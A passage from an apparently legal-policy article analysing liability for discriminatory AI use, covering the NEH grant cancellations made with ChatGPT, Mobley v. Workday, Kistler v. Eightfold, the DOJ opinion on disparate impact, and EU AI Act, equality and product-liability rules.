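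The government's best argument is that the grantees sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025, the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders indicating that ordinary federal courts probably cannot hear challenges to cancelled grants under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for contesting agency decisions (Blank Rome, *Supreme Court Weighs Second Time Jurisdiction Over Grant Termination Cases*, 2025). Justice Barrett, who had the deciding vote in the second case, thought that challenges to the cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims but challenges to the policy behind them do not (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*).

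McMahon replied that these grantees relied on the Constitution, not a contract, and that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear their free-speech claim or overturn an official decision. Her order cancels the termination notices and forbids the government to end the grants again on the same grounds, but she avoided requiring immediate payment, so grantees may have to bring a second case to get their money. She left the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided until the Supreme Court settles the question properly.

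In August 2026, another appeals court ruled similarly, blocking a mass freeze on Biden-era environmental and infrastructure grants but holding that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Any government appeal in the NEH case is likely to focus on whether courts can order agencies to pay. A reversal on that basis would leave open whether officials can blame a chatbot for the cancellations.

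The scholarly associations are separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. This appeal does not challenge the ruling on the cancelled grants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that they filed it in August 2025 and that the appeals court refused the following month to speed it up. The court scheduled the hearing for 29 May 2026.

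### Public bodies that sort people or projects with a chatbot

A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, but McMahon's reasoning about responsibility is simple enough to apply almost anywhere in government. An agency that adopts a chatbot's answer must defend it as its own. Saying that the software wrote it, or that nobody at the agency knows how the software interpreted the question, is not a defense.

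The ruling does not forbid agencies to use chatbots. An official could lawfully use one to find grants with overdue reports, then check each result and pass the list to whoever has the power to act. To show that the checking is real, the agency would need examples of answers its staff had rejected, which Fox did not have. The agency should also keep its prompts and the model's answers, and expect a court to read them.

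Defining the terms would also help with some of the problems. A careful definition of DEI would probably have spared the Boston Pops and the plastics project. It would have made the selection of grants on Black, Jewish and Native American history for cancellation more consistent, but it would not have made it any more lawful.

McMahon did not decide whether careless sorting by AI is unlawful in itself. The grantees had argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but she left that claim for later. If an agency asks a chatbot a lawful question, gets many wrong answers and acts on them, this ruling makes the agency responsible for the errors but doesn't establish that they break the law.

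The ruling also gives little guidance on bias that nobody intended or noticed, because McMahon's finding rested on explicit classifications. If a benefits office asked a model which applicants seemed reliable, and the model marked down people who wrote in African American English, race might never appear in the written reasons. Those applicants would have a much harder case than the humanities grantees did, because when a policy is neutral on its face, the Constitution requires proof of a discriminatory purpose as well as unequal results.

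## Mobley v. Workday and liability for biased hiring tools

Unlike the Constitution, federal employment law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact without proving intent to discriminate. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, tests whether they can bring that claim against the company that supplied the screening software as well as the employer that used it.

Workday sells human-resources software, and its screening tools are not general chatbots, but a hiring product built on GPT or Gemini would raise the same question of who is liable for a supplier's model. The plaintiffs also allege a form of inherited bias. As Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, they say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it to prefer people like those already hired.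 Workday disputes this. No court has yet found that its tools discriminate, and the rulings so far decide only whether and how the case can proceed.

### Whether a software company can be an employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in February 2023, after employers that used its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations, including that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He also alleged that another job required much the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for the same company, and that his résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests his race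 and approximate age.

Such a run of rejections is suspicious but proves little. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offer. But applications for competitive jobs are much less likely to succeed, and so many people apply through Workday that some would have such a run by chance.

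Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley file an amended one. She dismissed it partly because his own experience could not show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that she also found gaps in the intentional-discrimination claim, including on whether Mobley had disclosed his protected traits to Workday.

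The main question in July 2024 was whether the law covers a software supplier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination by race and sex, binds employers and "any agent" of an employer, as do the corresponding laws on age and disability. Workday argued that it was only a vendor. At the hearing it added that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do.

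Lin held that Workday had raised the second argument too late and that it also contradicted the wording of the statutes. In her view, a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and the laws do not distinguish between delegating to a person and delegating to software. As evidence of delegation, she cited the rejections in the middle of the night and Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

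*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains how the court distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out those over 40, the program's maker is not an agent, because the employer made that decision itself. Mobley alleges that Workday's software, by contrast, helps decide who deserves an interview.

Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

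She nevertheless dismissed the claims that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally and a California claim for aiding and abetting (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2024). Only the disparate-impact claims survived. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing calls a motion to dismiss "basically a legal 'So what?'", because the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law.

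The agency theory could still fail on the question of control. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer cannot see or direct how a proprietary model scores people. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, since an employer can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Workday's usual defence, as it told Fortune (2025), is that customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". This is awkward for Workday because control is one of the things the agency theory requires. But if the statement is accurate, it also undermines the claim that employers handed over the decision. That effect probably matters more, because an employer that really reviews every application has delegated very little.

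### The age claims go national

In May 2025, Lin had to decide whether Mobley and four other plaintiffs over 40 could invite people across the country to join their age claims in a collective action. Unlike most class actions, a collective action includes only people who opt in.

According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Workday argued that it had no uniform policy to challenge, because employers can turn the AI features on or off. It also argued that applicants' qualifications differed too much and that the group was too large to manage. Lin held that the use of Workday's AI recommendation system was itself a common policy, and that practical difficulties were no reason to leave people uninformed. She applied a low standard, "loosely akin to plausibility". The court takes a closer look in a second stage, after the two sides have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

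Chang says the collective may be the largest ever certified, because Workday had disclosed about 1.1 billion applications (not applicants). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and just over 15,000 did.

In July 2025, Judge Lin extended the case to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform. Lin considered what the software did for employers rather than who had built it, but she postponed ruling on the argument that its scoring algorithms were materially different. That argument may matter because two models trained on different data may not share a bias.

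### What the 2026 rulings added

Workday next argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, citing Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover them. In March 2026, Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. Workday also argued that earlier rulings in applicants' favour had relied on *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Lin held that the precedent she followed did not depend on *Chevron*.

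In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, because an appeal at that point would not advance the case (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A higher court could still disagree with her later, which would end the age collective's claim however strong its evidence.

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed further claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, including over rejections by employers outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Workday objected that the claims would apply California law outside the state. Lin disagreed because the alleged conduct took place in California, wherever the applicant lived. She also rejected the argument that Workday could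 be liable only if its customers were, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.

Lin also let Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, proceed with her claim. Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday said that this theory went beyond the changes the court had allowed, but Lin disagreed. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's new race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either one.

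### The evidence now in dispute

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

The dispute now covers Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting, and two HiredScore tools: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. This is plausible, because applicants can use Workday's website without its AI scoring them. Marbella (2026), in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*,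 found that the city of Baltimore used Workday but not its AI screening.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak, since the plaintiffs joined the case because employers had turned them down, and one would expect their outcomes to look alike in both groups. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, by age, with and without the feature.

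The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The lack of ages looks like the most serious gap in the age claim, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants are over 40. Graduation years might be a rough substitute where résumés include them.

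Workday's internal tests might answer the question, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday can still say publicly, as it told Marbella, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

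Workday also says its tools look only at qualifications and do not identify protected traits. Even if so, the tools could have a disparate impact, because a college or a career break can indicate those traits. But Morehouse did not necessarily count against Mobley, since some of the chat models in Karvonen and Marks's audit favoured candidates who went there.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff must show that the employer or its agent acted because of a protected trait. This is hard when another company built the model. The employer may not know how the model scores people, the supplier may never have checked it for bias, and the people whose past decisions shaped the training data are not defendants. A biased score alone therefore doesn't show intent. The evidence has to come from what people knew and did, such as an instruction to a developer or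 a decision to keep a feature after a test showed bias.

Disparate impact removes that problem but requires better statistics. The plaintiff must identify a particular practice and show that it caused a disparity. Under Title VII, the defendant can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary. Parsons Behle gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if the business needs it. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The defence is easier under the age law, where a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

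With an outside model, the necessary data is split between the supplier and its customers, and each customer may have configured the tool differently. A paired test that changed only the graduation year would be good evidence of causation, but only someone with access to the tool could run it. The supplier may also claim that its model predicts good performance, which deserves scrutiny if "good performance" means resembling people the employer hired and promoted in the past.

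Having a human review a tool's recommendations does not necessarily remove liability for its bias. Chang cites *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the final results are balanced. Chang would treat a supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment formally made every choice themselves, yet mostly followed biased advice.

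The same test suggests how the law might treat suppliers of general-purpose models. Chang says that when an employer downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the publisher is not the employer's agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. Chang also discusses a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court, in which a journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and soon recognized the answer as false. By analogy, a recruiter who asks a chatbot about one résumé and judges the reply probably remains the decision-maker. A company that builds an automated screening service on the same model looks much more like Workday.

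### The credit-reporting route in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Another group of applicants avoided the agency question when they sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for employers, in a California state court in January 2026. Chang reports that their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law.

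The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's reports on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal Act also covers background reports that employers use in hiring. Marbella explains that it requires companies to check the accuracy of such information, disclose it to the people concerned and correct disputed data. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants and ranked them without meeting these requirements.

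This route has a large practical advantage because the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores were biased against any group or that anyone intended to discriminate. They have to show that the scores fall under the Act and that Eightfold violated it. Chang thinks the choice reflects Eightfold's more limited role, since it recommends candidates to a recruiter and does not reject them itself.

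The route also does less to prevent bias. A company could disclose a score, correct every factual error in it and still mark down older applicants. But applicants who can see their reports are more likely to discover a pattern, so a win for the plaintiffs could make later discrimination cases easier to prove.

### The federal government abandons disparate impact

In 2024, the EEOC supported Mobley, whose case depends on the theory of disparate impact. In January 2025, it removed its guidance on the disparate impact of AI hiring tools. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC and the Justice Department dropped the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports.

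On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the EEOC's rules and guidance on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional. These include the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths guideline. The Justice Department argues that the rules pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the office accepts disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination".

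The worry about pressure is partly justified. An employer that adjusts a model until every racial group passes at the same rate is making decisions with race in mind, and a rejected applicant might sue over that. But disparate-impact law does not require equal results, and an employer can often reduce a disparity by dropping an irrelevant criterion for all applicants.

Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green considers it binding only on the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) calls it binding on all federal agencies. It is not a court ruling. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that it changes neither Title VII nor private plaintiffs' right to sue.

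*Mobley* can therefore continue. Chang argues that even the end of judicial deference to federal agencies does not weaken the case's agency theory, which rests on the long-established common-law meaning of the word "agent". The argument is convincing on that point, but it does not protect the disparate-impact claims if the Supreme Court adopts the Justice Department's view of the Constitution. Meanwhile, applicants have lost the support of an agency that could investigate an employer without their having to pay for a lawsuit.

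### State and city rules

State discrimination laws do not depend on the EEOC's policy. California's October 2025 rules define an employer's agent to include anyone who exercises a traditional employer function on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. This definition closely resembles Lin's July 2024 reasoning. Chang describes Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as independent, and treats their agreement as strong evidence that the theory is sound. But they were not fully independent, because the regulators and lawyers wrote after Lin's order and could borrow from it. The rule still matters because applicants suing under California law no longer have to rely only on a judge's interpretation.

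Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Like McMahon's answer to the officials who tried to blame ChatGPT for cancelling grants, the law prevents employers from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software, but applicants must still prove discrimination. New York City instead requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills.

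### An employer who knows

Masking, in which an employer picks a model for its bias, is disparate treatment. The closest precedent is the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which settled in August 2023. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports the EEOC's claim that the company's software asked for birth dates and automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An employer that bought a model for its bias against older people would be doing the same thing less visibly, because iTutorGroup's rule was written into the software's settings, while a model's bias might appear only in statistics.

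An employer might know that a tool is biased and keep it because it is cheap, while regretting the effect. A court could treat that knowledge as evidence of intent to discriminate, especially if a fairer tool was available at a similar price, but it would not have to. The table applies the existing rules to different situations, assuming that the disparity lacks a legal justification and, in all but the last row, that the supplier is the employer's agent. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these situations.

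| Situation | Employer's likely liability | Supplier's likely liability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company knows of the bias | Disparate impact | Disparate impact |
| The supplier builds in the bias and the employer does not know | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
| The employer picks the model for its bias and the supplier does not know | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
| The employer knows of the bias but keeps the model for another reason | Disparate impact, and possibly disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
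| The employer runs an open model itself and picked it for its bias | Disparate treatment | Probably none |

The federal retreat does little to protect an employer that wants a biased tool. Even the Office of Legal Counsel would impose liability where unequal effects create a strong inference of intent. Choosing the more biased of two otherwise similar models after seeing test results for both would support that inference.

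Obtaining the test results is harder. The privilege ruling in *Mobley* suggests that a company may be able to keep bias tests from plaintiffs by having its lawyers run them. An employer can also avoid learning of a bias by not testing, and Bloomberg Government reports that the June opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. Not testing makes intent harder to prove, but it leaves the employer open to a disparate-impact claim over a bias it could have found and fixed.

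## European Union law on discriminatory output

European Union (EU) law divides responsibility for discriminatory output among several sets of rules, whereas the US case *Mobley v. Workday* depends largely on whether a software supplier counts as an employer's agent. To see how the EU rules fit together, suppose a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to write job advertisements. A manager who wants fewer women to apply for an engineering job asks for an advertisement in the style of a rugby club's changing room. The request doesn't mention women, but the model has learned from its training data how people talk in such places. The company publishes the resulting text, which is full of banter, late nights and "killer instinct".

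The AI Act covers how providers develop AI models and how companies use them. Equality law prohibits discrimination, and liability law determines who pays for the harm it causes.

### What the provider owes before anyone uses the model

The AI Act applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since August 2025, these providers have had to document their models, tell developers who build on them what the models can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include any methods used to detect identifiable biases in the data, but the Act does not require every provider to remove the biases it finds. In *Generative Discrimination* (2024), legal scholars Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues regret that the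 Act has no explicit requirement to make generative models less biased.

Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act includes "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among the systemic risks that general-purpose AI models can pose. It also mentions the spread of discriminatory content, and lists misuse and model fairness among the conditions that affect systemic risk. However, a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't itself create a legal duty.

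The 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination appears only among the examples that providers should consider when they look for further systemic risks. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) objects that the Code prioritises "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the combined effect of many biased outputs.

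That approach can miss bias in job advertisements, for example. One sexist advertisement is not a systemic risk, but a model that makes millions of advertisements slightly more masculine might be. A provider could easily check for this by asking the model, in neutral words, for advertisements for many jobs and measuring how masculine the language is. It is unclear whether the Act requires such a test, and the test would not reveal what this manager did.

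### When the company takes on a provider's duties

The Act's strictest rules on bias apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk uses include recruitment, particularly placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

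The list does not mention writing job advertisements. A product sold for that purpose might still count as a recruitment system. But classification depends on the purpose the provider states, so a general chatbot is not high-risk just because someone could use it for hiring.

A company legally becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that turned a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would have to check the data, write the technical documentation and establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. It is much less clear that one manager changes a chatbot's purpose by asking it for an advertisement.

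The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended these rules in July 2026. The original provider must now give the new provider adequate documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption seems too generous, because a provider can put this restriction in its terms while knowing that customers use its chatbot for hiring. A separate rule may reduce this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on information and access.

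Companies that use a high-risk system (deployers) must also follow its instructions, assign people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and, where they control the input data, make sure that data is relevant and representative. Hacker and colleagues treat prompts as input data and suggest that one-sided prompts could breach this last duty. On that reading, the manager's request might be a breach if the system were high-risk. However, a rule about representative data fits a set of records better than a one-line request.

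The manager has no personal obligations under the Act, because the deployer is whoever has authority over the system's use, here the company. Even for an ordinary chatbot, the company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendments, it does not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Training would also do little to stop a manager who already knows the purpose of the wording.

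The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| New product liability rules | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
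| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppliers of hiring software therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

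### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find out whether a system treats groups differently, a company usually needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

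The company may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access, prevent other uses, record why it needed the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass the data to anyone else, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor.

Because sex is not a special category, the company could compare how many women and men applied after each advertisement without the exception, subject to the ordinary data protection rules. It would need the exception to run the same check for ethnic minorities. A paired test with invented candidates, like those in the hiring audits, doesn't require real people's data, and the exception doesn't apply where such a test is good enough.

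The exception permits companies to test for bias but does not require most of those it now covers to do so, and the text expressly states that the extension creates no such obligation. A company can therefore choose not to use the data to check whether its advertisements discriminate.

### Whether the advertisement is discrimination

Equality law is much harsher on the company. EU directives prohibit discrimination in recruitment and employment on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Liability is strict, so a victim need not prove intent or negligence. Hacker and colleagues expect courts to attribute a model's output to the company that deployed it, much as they attribute the conduct of employees. The company could not defend itself by blaming the chatbot or, in most cases, the manager.

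The EU's Court of Justice has held in two cases that a public statement can be discrimination even before anyone has been turned down. In *Feryn* (2008), a firm's director had said it would not hire "immigrants". In a 2020 case brought by an Italian association of lawyers, a speaker had said on the radio that he would not want to employ gay people. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from these cases. The statement must be public, it must have a real connection to an employer's recruitment policy, and the people affected must at least perceive it as having a decisive influence on hiring.

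A chatbot that tells a user that gay people should not be hired will usually fail this test, because its answer doesn't represent any employer's policy. A published job advertisement is obviously connected to recruitment. An advertisement saying that women need not apply would plainly be direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only in narrow circumstances, such as when the job really requires a person of one sex.

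The rugby-style advertisement is a harder case because it never mentions sex. It could still be indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, unless the company can objectively justify the wording. The women would have to show that the wording put them at a particular disadvantage, and the evidence that wording has this effect is mixed. In the study of simulated job seekers described earlier, women and men of the same race gave subtly exclusionary advertisements almost the same ratings.

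A company can be liable for discrimination without intent, but proof of a manager's discriminatory purpose can remove its easier defences. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters hung out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court of Justice indicated that an apparently neutral measure is direct discrimination if someone adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. By the same reasoning, an advertisement worded to keep women away would be direct discrimination. US law is similar in treating masking as disparate treatment.

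The best evidence would be the manager's requests to the chatbot, which the company holds. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the directives shift the burden of proof to the employer. But a woman who has seen only the advertisement may not be able to establish those facts.

The directives also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. They were written for instructions to people, such as a director telling a recruiter to reject women, and it is uncertain whether a prompt to an AI model would count. National law mainly determines whether the manager must pay anything personally, though the company may be able to discipline the manager under the employment contract.

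### Output that the legal categories fit badly

Much biased output is not used to make decisions about people. Hacker and colleagues sort such output into types and ask whether each could be direct discrimination or harassment. EU law defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment.

| Output | Direct discrimination | Harassment |
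|---|---|---|
| Negative statements about a group | Generally no | Possible |
| Hate speech | Yes, if connected to a decision such as hiring | Yes |
| Harmful stereotypes | Generally no | Generally no |
| Unbalanced portrayal of groups | Generally no | Generally no |
| Non-inclusive language | Generally no | Generally no |
| Putting a person in the wrong group | Disputed | Possible |

According to a *Washington Post* investigation that Hacker and colleagues cite, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced images of only non-white, mostly darker-skinned people when prompted for a person receiving social services, although 63% of US food stamp recipients were white. This kind of unbalanced portrayal appears only across many images. No single image is unlawful, and nobody in particular loses a benefit because of it. Lawyers would also have to agree whether to compare the images with equal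 numbers of each group, the real proportions, or some target.

In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a bank did not discriminate against a female customer by using grammatically masculine words for customers in its forms. Using a model that writes German in the same way therefore probably breaks no general rule. But the case concerned bank forms, so the ruling may not cover an employer's job advertisements.

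Harassment is the most promising legal category for abusive chatbot output. A German labour court once held that racist graffiti in a workplace toilet did not create a hostile enough environment to count as harassment. Hacker and colleagues think a chatbot is different because conversation is the whole service. They would also presume that a model makes the same insulting statement to other users unless the company proves that the output was highly unusual.

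That presumption is reasonable when the user asked an ordinary question. It is much weaker when the user worked to obtain the insult, because few other people will type the same words and an insult is hard to call unwanted by the user who asked for it. The people insulted may still have a claim if someone publishes the output.

### Who can claim compensation

Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the money doesn't go to victims. People can complain to the authorities under the Act, and a complaint may help them obtain evidence. The Omnibus confirms that public bodies responsible for non-discrimination can go through the authority that supervises a system to request documents kept under the Act. There may be few such documents for an ordinary chatbot.

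The equality directives are the main route to compensation. The directive on sex discrimination requires countries to provide compensation that is effective, dissuasive and proportionate to the damage. But an advertisement that succeeds in excluding a group leaves no rejected applicants from that group. In *Feryn*, an equality body brought the case and the Court of Justice did not require an identifiable victim. Such cases can lead to a fine or an order to stop, but a woman who never applied would have trouble showing what she lost.

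Product liability law would be a way to hold the model's provider liable. The EU's rules on defective products date from 1985, and the new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money.

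The directive does not cover discrimination as such. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Hacker and colleagues quote its Recital 24, under which financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A woman who became clinically depressed after seeing biased advertisements might have a covered injury, but she would still have to show that a defect in the model caused it, which would be nearly impossible if a manager had asked the model for the biased wording.

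The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, was more promising because it would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Its explanatory text mentioned the right to non-discrimination. But Hacker and colleagues doubted that it would help much, because claimants would still have needed a lot of evidence and a national law that recognised the harm. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, similarly argues that both liability frameworks concentrate on material harm and neglect bias. The withdrawal may therefore have made little difference to victims of discrimination.

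Politicians are now debating whether to revive it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left, and attributes the renewed interest partly to incidents involving AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. The comparison is a good argument for liability in general, but product liability law already covers the kind of damage an exploding charger causes. A new law would have to name discrimination explicitly to help the women in the example.

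### Joint liability, or disclosure and evaluation

Hacker and colleagues would make providers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discriminatory output. The victim could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other, according to their contract or their degree of fault. Suppose a court awards a woman €10,000 and considers the provider 10% at fault and the employer that deployed the model 90% at fault. She could collect all €10,000 from the provider, which could then recover €9,000 from the employer. If the employer were bankrupt, the provider would bear the loss instead of the woman.

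Their main argument is that providers should have a financial reason to reduce bias, because they profit from their models and often cause the bias through their training data, human feedback or settings. An employer can't retrain someone else's model. Hacker and colleagues point out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission made a similar argument against Workday.

Raman and colleagues start from the objection that a provider can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. What counts as fair depends on the context, and such a model is offered for thousands of purposes. They would therefore not require a particular result, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. They also doubt that careful selection of training data can ensure fairness, because researchers know too little about how training choices affect later uses.

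Hacker and colleagues partly agree, since they consider it practically impossible to predict a model's output from its training data alone. They still want the AI Act's rules on biased training data to cover general-purpose models, with providers using the best available methods. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether providers should have to act, and pay for it, before anyone can reliably predict a model's output.

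Raman and colleagues would instead require providers and deployers to supply information. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose who uses their models, or at least disclose enough for outside researchers to study the question. Deployers would disclose information about their users and any personalisation, and evaluate the model's output and its effects on their organisation's decisions and on society.

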